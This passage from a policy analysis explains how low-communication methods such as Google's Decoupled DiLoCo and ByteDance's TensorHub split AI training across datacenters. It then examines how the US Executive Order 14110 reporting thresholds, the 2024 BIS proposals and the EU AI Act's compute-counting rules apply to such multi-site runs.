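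Communicating once every *H* steps cuts traffic by a factor of about *H*. But the longer the learners train separately, the more they diverge, and the less their average resembles the update that synchronous training would have made. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) found that going from 100 to 1,000 steps between exchanges had little effect on a model with 160 million parameters, but made models with 600 million and 1.5 billion parameters noticeably worse. Google used a much shorter interval of 24 steps in its 2026 experiments.

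### Sending the model in fragments

In the original method, the links are idle for *H* steps and then have to carry the whole model at once. At two bytes per parameter, a 12-billion-parameter model is 24 gigabytes, which would take 96 seconds to send at 2 gigabits per second, or 38 seconds at 5.

Streaming DiLoCo, a version from 2025, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them in turn. Google used 24 fragments, so the learners exchange one at every step and the whole model every 24 steps. For the 12-billion-parameter model, an average fragment is 1 gigabyte and takes 1.6 to 4 seconds to send.

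The learners also keep training while a fragment is in transit. In Google's set-up, the merged fragment comes back two steps later and overwrites the learner's own version, discarding any changes made in the meantime. Streaming DiLoCo had sometimes blended the two versions, but Douillard and colleagues found that simple replacement worked best with more learners.

### A synchronizer that does not wait for everyone

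Streaming DiLoCo still kept the learners synchronized, so one slow or broken learner could hold up the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo avoids this with a central program called the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors. The syncer collects a fragment from whichever learners are ready, applies the outer optimizer and sends the result to all of them. It can proceed with only one ready learner, but it normally waits up to one step for the others. This doesn't delay training, because the learners keep working while the syncer waits.

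The grace period kept the chips busy with little loss in the model's performance. Google tested it on a 2-billion-parameter model, with four learners on one generation of TPU and four on another. The slowest learner was 18 per cent behind the fastest, and Google added further random variation. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, the chips spent only 84 per cent of their time on useful work. When it went ahead as soon as the first was ready, the chips were busy all the time, but the model's average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. With the grace period, the chips were still busy all the time and the score was 37.0.

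The syncer gives more weight to learners that have processed more text. A learner's weight is the number of tokens it has processed multiplied by its average number of tokens per step, so a learner that processes half as many tokens as another in the same number of steps gets a quarter of the weight. Broken chips can cause this gap by leaving a learner with smaller batches.

Douillard and colleagues also found that the learners' changes point in almost unrelated directions, so they partly cancel out when averaged. The average change gets shorter with the square root of the number of learners, so with 16 learners it is only about a quarter as long as each learner's own change. For most of the model, the syncer therefore averages the directions and lengths separately, then combines them. With 16 learners, this raised a small model's average image score from 28.2 to 33.6.

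Loose coordination in Google's early systems made experiments hard to repeat. Decoupled DiLoCo deals with this by logging which learners took part in each update and when each learner received it. Engineers can replay the log and get exactly the same parameters.

### The run across four regions

The 12-billion-parameter run had eight learners: one in the Midwest, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and three in the West. Douillard and colleagues do not give the distances between them or say whether learners in the same region shared a site.

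The run was about as fast as one with all eight learners in the same datacenter. Exchanges took longer over the slow links, but each finished within one training step, so the chips did not have to wait.

Douillard writes that the system was more than 20 times faster than "conventional synchronization methods". The comparison is with ordinary data parallelism between the same distant learners, on links where Google had reserved no extra bandwidth. Data parallelism is slow on such links because each of the eight learners in a ring all-reduce would have to send 42 gigabytes at every step, which takes 67 to 168 seconds at 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

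The paper puts the difference at more than 10 to 20 times and calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because a developer planning a large run would arrange enough bandwidth in advance. With a suitable link, NVIDIA's synchronous training over 1,000 kilometres lost less than 4 per cent of its speed. Google's result shows that a developer can train across regions without such a link, but not that doing so is faster than using one.

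The paper reports only the speed of the four-region run. It gives no test scores for the finished model, so the evidence on quality comes from other experiments.

### How much bandwidth the method saves

According to Google's announcement, training across eight datacenters needs 198 gigabits per second of bandwidth with data parallelism and 0.84 with Decoupled DiLoCo. The paper confirms both numbers, but they come from a simulation of a model with 5 billion parameters. The simulation assumes that each step takes one second and that the chips spend 95 per cent of their time computing.

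Decoupled DiLoCo needs about 236 times less bandwidth than data parallelism. Sending one fragment per step instead of the whole model accounts for a factor of 24. Decoupled DiLoCo also has about 1.8 seconds for each exchange at the simulated speeds, compared with about 0.7 for data parallelism, which adds a factor of 2.5. The remaining factor of 4 comes from compressing each number from 16 bits to 4. Developers can compress the gradients in data parallelism too, so it is fairer to compare the methods without compression. Decoupled DiLoCo then needs 3.3 gigabits per second, 60 times less than data parallelism.

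In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, compression to 4 bits raised the model's error by only 0.09 per cent, but compression to 2 bits raised it by 32 per cent.

The bandwidth needed still grows with the model. For a model with two trillion parameters, an average fragment would be about 167 gigabytes. Sending one fragment during each 20-second step would take 67 gigabits per second, or 17 with 4-bit compression. Both figures are well above the 2 to 5 gigabits per second in Google's run, but tiny compared with the 400 terabits per second of Microsoft's AI network. A developer could reduce the bandwidth further by exchanging fragments less often, though this might lower the model's quality.

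### Simulated failures on a million chips

Google developed Decoupled DiLoCo as much to cope with failures as to save bandwidth. If a chip fails, only its learner has to stop and reorganise. A learner that has been offline for a long time copies the current state from a healthy one, much as a returning replica does in Meta's system, while the others continue training.

Douillard and colleagues simulated this for clusters of up to 2.4 million chips, assuming each chip fails once a year on average. In a cluster of 1.2 million chips, one would fail every 26 seconds. The table gives the simulated share of the cluster's time spent on useful training.

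| Method | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism without elasticity | 72% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| Data parallelism with elasticity | 88% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | 98% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 learners | 99% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

The 88 per cent figure is more relevantly compared with 58 per cent than with the 27 per cent in the announcement, because Google had already trained Gemini 2.5 with elasticity, which lets a run continue without its broken parts.

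Even the gap between 58 and 88 per cent depends on a pessimistic assumption about how often chips fail. At the rate Meta reported for Muse Wonder, each GPU would go more than five years between interruptions, and 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 224,000 chips in Google's simulation. The simulated results for 150,000 and 300,000 chips suggest that elastic data parallelism would then achieve 80 to 88 per cent, and eight learners 96 to 98 per cent. The gain would still be worthwhile on such an expensive cluster, but only about half as large.

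The method may also help if a whole site fails, which Google did not test in its earlier publications. Douillard reports that training continued when the researchers deliberately removed entire learners, and that the learners rejoined afterwards. Neither account describes a real power cut or a broken cable between regions.

### Whether the models are as good

To compare quality, Google trained customised versions of its Gemma 4 models both with data parallelism and with Decoupled DiLoCo using eight learners. These were real training runs on at most thousands of chips. The scores below are averages of seven text tests and seven image tests, for runs without failures. The last model listed is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 2.8 billion parameters per token.

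| Model | Training tokens | Text: data parallelism | Text: Decoupled DiLoCo | Images: data parallelism | Images: Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |
| 5 billion | 1 trillion | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Mixture of experts | 170 billion | 68.4 | 67.9 | 54.9 | 55.1 |

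(One of the paper's tables gives different averages for the 2-billion-parameter model, but they do not match the individual scores listed below them.)

Douillard and colleagues conclude that Decoupled DiLoCo matches data parallelism at every model size. Their text results support this, but their image results are mixed. In the shorter runs, Decoupled DiLoCo scored slightly lower on images for all three dense models (which use all their parameters for every token), and at 9 billion parameters it was behind on six of the seven tests. The difference disappeared when the 5-billion-parameter model was trained on a trillion tokens. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on 1.3 trillion tokens scored 52.1 on images with Decoupled DiLoCo and 50.6 with data parallelism. Long training runs therefore seem to suit the method, which is encouraging for larger models.

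The mixture-of-experts result was less predictable. Developers train these models to spread tokens evenly among their experts, but each learner processes only its own share of the text, so it cannot balance the load across the whole run. This limitation did not noticeably harm the models Google tested, the larger of which used 3.8 billion parameters per token.

The researchers also trained models while removing chips to mimic failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips. Under these simulated failures, the 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on text and 58.6 on images, and the mixture-of-experts model averaged 68.4 and 54.3. All four scores were close to those from training without failures.

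After further training of the 5-billion-parameter models, the results were more mixed. The Decoupled DiLoCo model scored lower than the data-parallel model on a knowledge test (18.6 versus 21.4) but higher on mathematics (35.4 versus 23.8). The version trained with simulated failures scored 28.7 on mathematics. With so few models, it is hard to tell how much of these differences comes from the training method and how much from chance.

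### Larger models and other owners

All of these models are far smaller than the leading ones. Training 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, by the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token. That is less than a three-thousandth of 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26.

Douillard and colleagues expect the method to compare better with data parallelism as models grow, and their longer runs offer some support. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* gives a reason for caution, because long intervals between exchanges harmed its larger models more. The two findings are compatible because Google's interval was short, but a developer with slow links and a very large model would be under pressure to use a longer one.

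In Google's tests with 2-billion-parameter models, results were about the same with two, four or eight learners and slightly worse with 16. The researchers think larger models and longer training could make up for the drop.

Low-communication training does not reduce the total computing a model needs. Google demonstrated this with "scavenging", or borrowing chips that are free elsewhere. It trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 128 billion tokens with four permanent learners and added up to 12 more for part of the run. Adding all 12 cut training time to 62 per cent of the original, but the number of tokens and FLOP stayed the same, so both runs would fall on the same side of a model-based threshold.

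A larger model trained with a related method already existed when Google published its results. Douillard and colleagues cite Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues trained over the internet with "trustless peers", contributors who do not have to trust one another. It has 72 billion parameters, six times as many as Google's four-region model but far fewer than the largest models.

Google owned every site in its run, and its Pathways software coordinated all the learners. Institutions that want to pool their chips have a harder task because, according to *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), their GPUs sit behind firewalls and run incompatible software that no single operator controls. The four-region run avoided these problems, so it is evidence about training over slow links within one company but only weak evidence about cooperation between several.

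Douillard calls the method practical for "production-level" training and describes it as one of several approaches Google is exploring. The announcement does not name a Gemini model trained this way.

### Reinforcement learning divided between sites

Reinforcement learning can also tolerate a slow link between the chips that train a model and those that generate its attempts at a task. The attempts are text and take up little space. The only large transfer is the updated model, which goes to the chips that generate attempts. Those chips can work with slightly outdated parameters for a while.

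*TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how this works between two datacenters. TensorHub is a system for distributing updated models at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In reinforcement learning, generating attempts can take more than 90 per cent of the time, so developers look for extra GPUs to do it, and the free ones may be in another datacenter.

In the test, 16 GPUs in one datacenter trained a 9-billion-parameter model, while eight in another generated its attempts. Those eight GPUs worked in four pairs, and each pair held a full copy of the model. Each machine had a 200-gigabit-per-second connection to the other datacenter.

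With ByteDance's older system, all four pairs fetched the updated model over the long link at once. They competed for the same connection, and every GPU waited 7.8 seconds in a 68-second training step. With TensorHub, one pair fetched the model in 2.5 seconds, and the other pairs then copied it over the fast local network in 0.45 seconds. This shortened the step to 60 seconds.

TensorHub can also download the new model into ordinary memory in the background while the GPUs continue with the old one. The first pair then stops for only 0.21 seconds to load it. TensorHub cut the GPUs' waiting time by a factor of up to 19. Total training time fell by much less because waiting had taken up only about a ninth of each step.

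The test used 24 GPUs, but the approach should also work for larger models. Ye and colleagues say models can take up several terabytes and updates typically happen every few minutes to tens of minutes. Sending one terabyte at 200 gigabits per second takes 40 seconds, which would easily fit between two updates. It would take 27 to 67 minutes over Google's links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, so the attempts would often come from a very outdated model. Reinforcement learning is therefore easier to coordinate across sites than other training, but a very large model still needs a fairly fast link.

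The GPUs that generate the attempts need a complete copy of the model, so a developer that uses a second datacenter for this must also store the model there. ByteDance uses TensorHub in production, but Ye and colleagues do not say which models it has trained across datacenters or where the two test datacenters were.

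## The US reporting rule of 2023 and its single-datacenter test

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, used both a model-based and a facility-based threshold, so it shows how much the choice between them can matter when a training run is split across datacenters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but it remains the clearest example of a facility-based threshold.

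### Two reporting duties

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to provide information for national defence. Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to introduce two reporting duties.

The first duty applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models", which are large, general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Developers had to report their training plans, who held the finished parameters and how those parameters were protected. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities. The second duty required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power.

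Only the second duty mentioned location. A developer's account of its physical security might reveal where it trained a model, but the order did not require a list of sites.

The Commerce Department was supposed to set the exact thresholds. Until then, temporary ones applied, which appear in the order's text in the Federal Register. The model threshold was more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. A cluster counted if its machines met three conditions:

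- They were "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
- They were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s".
- They had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

### What counted as a cluster

The order did not define "datacenter", so it would have been unclear whether Meta's five-building cluster of 129,000 H100 GPUs counted as one datacenter or five. At 16-bit precision, the whole cluster has a top speed of about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which is above the threshold, but the average building has only about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Meta would have had to report the cluster if it counted as one datacenter, but not if each building counted separately.

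"Transitively" means that the connection can pass through other equipment. If machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, A and C belong to the same cluster. This suits datacenters, where GPUs communicate through several layers of switches. The minimum link speed excluded large collections of servers with slower connections, but AI clusters easily exceed it.

The "theoretical maximum" is the chips' rated speed, not the speed they reach in a real run. An owner can calculate it from the number and type of chips, but it also depends on the numerical precision, with lower precision giving a higher speed. The order did not specify a precision, as Data Center Dynamics pointed out in the week Biden signed it. The publication thought 16-bit was most likely, because AI companies usually report their performance at that precision.

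An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the threshold was equivalent to about 100,000 of these chips. At 8-bit precision, about 50,000 would be enough. If a cluster exactly at the threshold ran at 40 per cent of its top speed, it would reach the model threshold in

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds

or about 29 days. The cluster threshold therefore picked out datacenters that could complete a reportable training run in about a month.

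As chips get faster, fewer are needed to reach a fixed threshold. At the 4-bit speed Google gives for its TPU 8t, about 7,900 chips would reach 10^20 operations per second, fewer than the 9,600 in a single pod. The 4-bit figure probably overstates how fast the chips can train a model, but nothing in the order ruled out using it.

### Two campuses, two clusters

Because of the co-location condition, two campuses training one model counted as two clusters, however fast the link between them. If a developer used 60,000 H100s at each of two campuses, each campus would have a top speed of about 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, so neither would be a reportable cluster. Running at 40 per cent of top speed, the two together would perform 10^26 operations in about 24 days.

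The developer would still have had to report the model under the separate model threshold. The government would therefore have known about the run, but not necessarily where the chips were or who owned them. This gap mattered most when one company owned the datacenters and another trained the model, as with Microsoft and OpenAI.

The co-location condition would matter less for the largest sites. Epoch AI's estimate for Microsoft's Atlanta site works out at an average of 1.5 × 10^20 operations per second, so the site would exceed the cluster threshold on its own. If a developer trained one model across the Atlanta and Wisconsin sites, Microsoft would probably have to report two clusters, but its reports would not necessarily show that both were training the same model.

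### Foreign customers of US cloud companies

Section 4.2(c) of the order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign customer who rents their computing power to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The legal basis was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president powers over foreign transactions during a national emergency.

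This section joined the two tests with "and", so until the department set its own conditions, a model counted only if it required more than 10^26 operations and its developer trained it on a cluster that met all three conditions, including co-location. A model that a foreign customer trained on the two campuses in the example above would have been outside the definition, although a US developer would have had to report the same model.

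The combined test also excluded some runs at one site. A campus with 60,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about seven weeks, but its top speed was too low to meet the cluster condition. The wording was less clear for a run split between two sites that were each above the threshold, because it referred to training on "a computing cluster" in the singular.

The law firm Fenwick published a broader reading of this restriction. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned wrote that the order's 10^26 threshold applied only if a single datacenter of the specified size did the computing. That is true for foreign cloud customers under section 4.2(c)(iii), which Harned cites, but not for the general duty on developers, because section 4.2(b)(i) sets the same number without mentioning a cluster. Harned's more cautious suggestion that distributed training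 might avoid "certain regulatory requirements regarding computing clusters" does fit the text.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed its rules for cloud companies in January 2024, in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Its definition of a covered model did not include a single-datacenter test. The Bureau planned to publish the technical conditions separately and update them as the technology changed.

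Under the proposal, a cloud company would have 15 days to report a covered deal. Its report would identify the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the main type of chip. The company would also have to obtain and pass on reports from foreign resellers of its services.

In the Bureau's example, a US company trains a model for a foreign customer on equipment in a building that a third company owns. The US company, not the building's owner, would have to report the run. But the proposal did not explain how to count a run that a customer divided among several cloud companies, each of which might know only about its own part. A company would have to report only if it had "knowledge" of a covered deal, which included awareness that one was highly probable. The proposal also excluded foreign subsidiaries of US cloud companies, so it might have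 covered only part of a run that used datacenters in several countries.

### The 2024 proposal dropped the co-location words

In September 2024, the Bureau proposed permanent reporting rules for developers and cluster owners (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal kept the model threshold but changed the definition of a cluster.

| | Order: developers and cluster owners | Order: foreign cloud customers | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
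|---|---|---|---|
| Operations used for training | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Location of the machines | A single datacenter | A single datacenter | No condition |
| Link speed | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Cluster's top speed, per second | 10^20 operations | 10^20 operations | More than 10^20 operations, "without sparsity" |
| How the tests worked | Separately | Both required | Separately |

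The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) noted that the proposed cluster threshold was higher than the order's because it required a faster link speed. But the proposal also dropped the co-location condition, so its definition could cover machines at several sites. The Bureau did not explain either change.

The phrase "without sparsity" excludes the higher speed that some chips reach by skipping zeros in their calculations. Manufacturers often advertise this higher speed, which for an H100 is twice the ordinary speed. The Bureau also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third counts as two operations, but it did not say which numerical precision to use.

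Under the proposed definition, Google's four-region run would still have counted as using separate clusters, because the links between regions carried only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, far below the limit of 300. Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta sites are harder to classify, because the Bureau did not specify whether the limit applied to the whole link or to each machine's share of it. Their network can carry up to 400 terabits per second in total, far above the limit, but that is only about 1.2 gigabits per second for each of Atlanta's estimated 330,000 GPUs.

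The proposal also kept the phrase "data center networking", which might not cover a network between states, even if it was fast enough. Dropping the co-location condition therefore made it possible to treat two campuses as one cluster, but left it unclear whether they would count as one.

The model threshold was simpler to apply to a run split across datacenters because the Bureau's definition of a training run set no condition on location. It covered any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including both initial training and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

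The proposal would have required reports from citizens, permanent residents and other individuals in the United States, and from organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* noted that the proposal did not mention subsidiaries. A branch is part of the same company, but a subsidiary is legally separate, so it was unclear whether a US developer would have to report a cluster that its foreign subsidiary owned. The law firm also thought the rule would cover foreign organisations located in the United States, but the definition's category for those located in the country included only individuals.

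Companies would have had to report every quarter on their current activities and plans for the next six months. The Bureau would then have sent more detailed questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. The Bureau estimated that at most 15 companies were above the thresholds.

### What the commenters wanted

Industry groups mainly objected to the paperwork. The trade association CCIA (2024) wanted reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer follow-up questions. SIIA's *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) also argued for less frequent reports, while the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) asked for annual ones. Neither CCIA nor SIIA commented on the removal of the co-location condition.

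Some of their technical questions would still have affected split runs. CCIA found the definition of a training run unclear and asked for a list of excluded activities. Such a list could have clarified whether to count computing at a second site that only produced training data or attempts for reinforcement learning. Both groups recommended the counting principles of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that developers would calculate totals consistently. They also asked what owners should do about a cluster they had already reported and were still using.

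Other commenters wanted the government to go further. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the rule and urged Congress to authorise it explicitly, which could have given it a firmer basis than an executive order. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024) proposed a registry of chips to track large concentrations of computing hardware. Depending on its design, a registry could have recorded chips at two linked campuses without regulators first having to decide whether the campuses formed one cluster.

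### Revocation and what remains

The order led to at least one round of reporting. On 26 January 2024, the Bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing or planning dual-use foundation models. A company that owned a large cluster but had no such plans may not have received it.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The document directed two of his policy advisers to review what agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it where appropriate. The revocation did not by itself withdraw the proposed rules, but there appears to be no public record of the Bureau putting the September 2024 rule into force.

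The cloud proposal's legal position is more complicated because it relied on two executive orders, one of which has been revoked. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not final, based on a copy of the text from March 2025. Executive Order 13984, issued in January 2021, requires rules for checking the identity of foreign cloud customers. A White House notice from March 2025 still cites that order, while noting that Biden's Executive Order 14110 was revoked. The 2021 order could therefore still support identity checks, but the specific instruction to report training runs came from Biden's order.

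As of December 2026, no general federal rule appears to require reporting a large computing cluster, and the main bills before Congress focus on companies that develop AI models.

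## The EU AI Act: counting all the computing behind a model

Under the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, the strictest rules for AI models depend on the total computing behind a model and on whether the model reaches the European market. The Act sets no threshold for the size of a datacenter or cluster, so regulators do not have to decide whether two linked campuses count as one.

### The presumption at 10^25 FLOP

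The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. It sets no computing threshold for these models, but the European Commission, the EU's executive body, suggests one in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model probably qualifies if it was trained using more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

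Article 51 of the EU AI Act creates a more strictly regulated class for models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. A model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this test once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also add models below that threshold if their capabilities or impact are equivalent.

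The Act's threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order. A cluster running at the speed Meta measured in its test with 98,000 GPUs would pass it in less than three days.

The Act calls the company responsible for a model its provider. Providers must evaluate models with systemic risk, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. They must also protect these models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack. In a data-parallel run, this duty of protection should extend to every site, because each holds a complete copy of the model.

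### Notifying the Commission

A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that the model will meet it. Developers reserve computing power long before they use it, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, they should notify the Commission then. If it is lower, they have to keep checking their actual and expected use throughout the model's life.

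The notification should give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider reached it. Under the guidelines, the provider does not have to give the number or location of the sites. For more detail, the Commission can request the provider's technical documentation, which it says must describe the training process, the computing resources and the energy used. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can itself classify the model and fine the provider.

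Providers can contest the presumption when they notify the Commission. They have to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, for instance with benchmark results or forecasts. The Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold and will not accept the argument that safety measures have removed the risk. The provider's duties end only when the Commission informs it that its argument has succeeded.

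The comparison is based on what the model can do, so splitting a training run across sites is not in itself a defence. But if a low-communication method produced a weaker model, the provider could use the benchmark results to support its case.

### What providers have to count

As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. It gives these examples:

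| Computing used for | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters, including in later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including data the provider discards | Yes |
| Training weights that the provider merges, averages or uses as a starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-team tests | No |
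| Research and failed experiments that improve the model only through what staff learn | No |
| Training a "parent" model whose knowledge the provider distils into the new one | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score attempts in reinforcement learning | No |
| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | No |

Discarded data can add a lot to the total. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computing for all 100, because it needed them all to find the best ones.

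Under these rules, a site's computing counts even if the site only produces private training data for a model at another site. The same should apply to a site that generates attempts for reinforcement learning. The guidelines do not mention such attempts by name, but the attempts contribute to the model's capabilities and closely resemble synthetic data. Excluding them would leave out the work of most of the chips used in that phase of training.

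Ball and Ramakrishnan asked whether to count work that a developer repeats after a crash. The guidelines have no explicit rule for this, but the answer will rarely matter much. In Google's Gemini 2.5 run, repeats and rollbacks made up about 4.5 per cent of the steps, while the Commission allows an error of 30 per cent in the total computing reported.

### Averaged weights and low-communication training

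The rule on averaged weights matters for methods such as DiLoCo, which combine separately trained copies of a model. Without the rule, a run at eight sites could look like eight smaller runs, each with its own compute total. Under the guidelines, the provider must add these totals together.

DiLoCo averages the changes in the parameters rather than the parameters themselves, but this should not affect the count. All the copies start each round from the same parameters, so averaging the changes is the same as averaging the copies, apart from the outer optimizer's extra adjustment. The general rule gives the same result, because each copy's separate steps contribute directly to the final model.

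Under the EU AI Act, the computing from all four regions of Google DeepMind's run would count toward a single total. Link speed, which mattered under the 2024 US proposal, and how often the regions exchange data would make no difference.

Besides DiLoCo, the rule covers developers that train several models separately and merge them once at the end, and developers that start from existing weights.

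### An example with three sites in three countries

Suppose a developer trains one model at three sites, each in a different country and each with 4,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The Commission lets providers estimate the total from the hardware:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *C* is the training compute, *N* the number of chips, *L* the time in seconds, *H* each chip's top speed and *U* the share of that speed the chips actually reach. The Commission puts the H100's top speed at 989 trillion FLOP/s. If the chips reach 40 per cent of it for 2.53 million seconds, or about 29 days, each site performs

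4,000 × 2.53 × 10^6 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^24 FLOP

and the model's total is

3 × 4 × 10^24 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The model passes the threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 24 days, although no site reaches it alone. The developer would have to notify the Commission much earlier, because it could already tell from its plan that the run would exceed the threshold. Under Biden's order, none of the three sites would have been a reportable cluster, since each has about a twenty-fifth of the necessary computing speed.

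For many large language models, providers can instead use the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would therefore need

6 × 2 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This method gives the same result whether the developer uses one site or thirty. The Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, which avoids one of the uncertainties in the US order.

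The estimate must be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30 per cent. If the estimate is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the real total could be anywhere between 8.4 × 10^24 and 1.56 × 10^25. The margin does not change the threshold, so the provider has to notify even though the real total might be below it. The provider must also document its method, assumptions and uncertainties.

Even if three cloud companies owned the sites, the duty to notify would fall on the developer, which planned the whole run and knows the total amount of computing.

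The developer would have a reasonable chance of contesting the presumption successfully. Its model would have used about a fortieth of the computing that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, so it might well be less capable than the most advanced models.

### Territorial reach

The duty is the same whichever countries the three sites are in. Under Article 2 of the Act, the rules apply to providers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that placing a model on the market means first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Offering it through a chatbot, a cloud service or a download is enough.

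A US company that trains a model entirely in the United States therefore has the same duties as one that trains its model in France, if both offer their models in the EU. Using a French datacenter does not by itself bring a model under these rules if the developer sells it only outside the EU.

If a developer supplies a model to a customer outside the EU, and the customer builds it into a product for the EU market, the Commission normally treats the developer as the provider. The customer becomes the provider instead if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded use in the EU.

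Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing its model on the market. This gives the Commission someone to deal with inside its jurisdiction. Providers of some open-source models are exempt, unless the model poses systemic risk.

The Act has a similar territorial rule for copyright. Every provider of a general-purpose model needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. Recital 106 applies this to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever the copying for training took place. This is meant to stop companies from gaining an advantage in Europe by training under weaker copyright rules elsewhere.

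Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties on their own. A duty to have a copyright policy is different from liability for infringement. Courts decide that liability under copyright law, and the decision can depend heavily on where the model was trained.

### Models that stay inside a company

These rules generally do not apply to a model that its developer never offers in the EU, directly or through customers, however much computing was used to train it. Models that companies use only internally are harder to classify.

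The Commission treats some internal use of a model as placing it on the market. This applies if a company uses the model for processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A bank that trained a large model and used it to decide on loans to European customers would probably be covered. It is less clear whether an AI developer would be covered if it used an unreleased model only to help its own researchers.

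Recital 97 of the EU AI Act exempts purely internal processes that meet neither condition, but adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". This could mean that a model above 10^25 FLOP loses the exemption for internal use. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope just because it stays in-house.

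The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks this puts initial training outside the Act, but only until the developer deploys the model, even if only internally. Apollo acknowledges some uncertainty, because Article 2 mentions placing general-purpose models on the market but not putting them into service.

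The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares (2026), for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. This fits the requirement to notify before training begins if the developer intends to release the model in Europe, but the argument is weaker if the developer never means to release it. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there was no clear consensus about models still in testing, because the Act is product legislation built around placing something on the market.

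A developer may train a model before deciding whether to offer it in Europe. The Commission says the duty to notify covers models "to be placed on the EU market", but that doesn't settle when the two-week notification period begins for a developer that hasn't yet decided.

### Who is the provider when several organisations train together?

The Act defines the provider as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The definition doesn't depend on who owns the chips. If OpenAI trained a model at several Microsoft sites and released it under its own name, OpenAI would be the provider. A company that paid another to train a model and released it under its own name would also be the provider.

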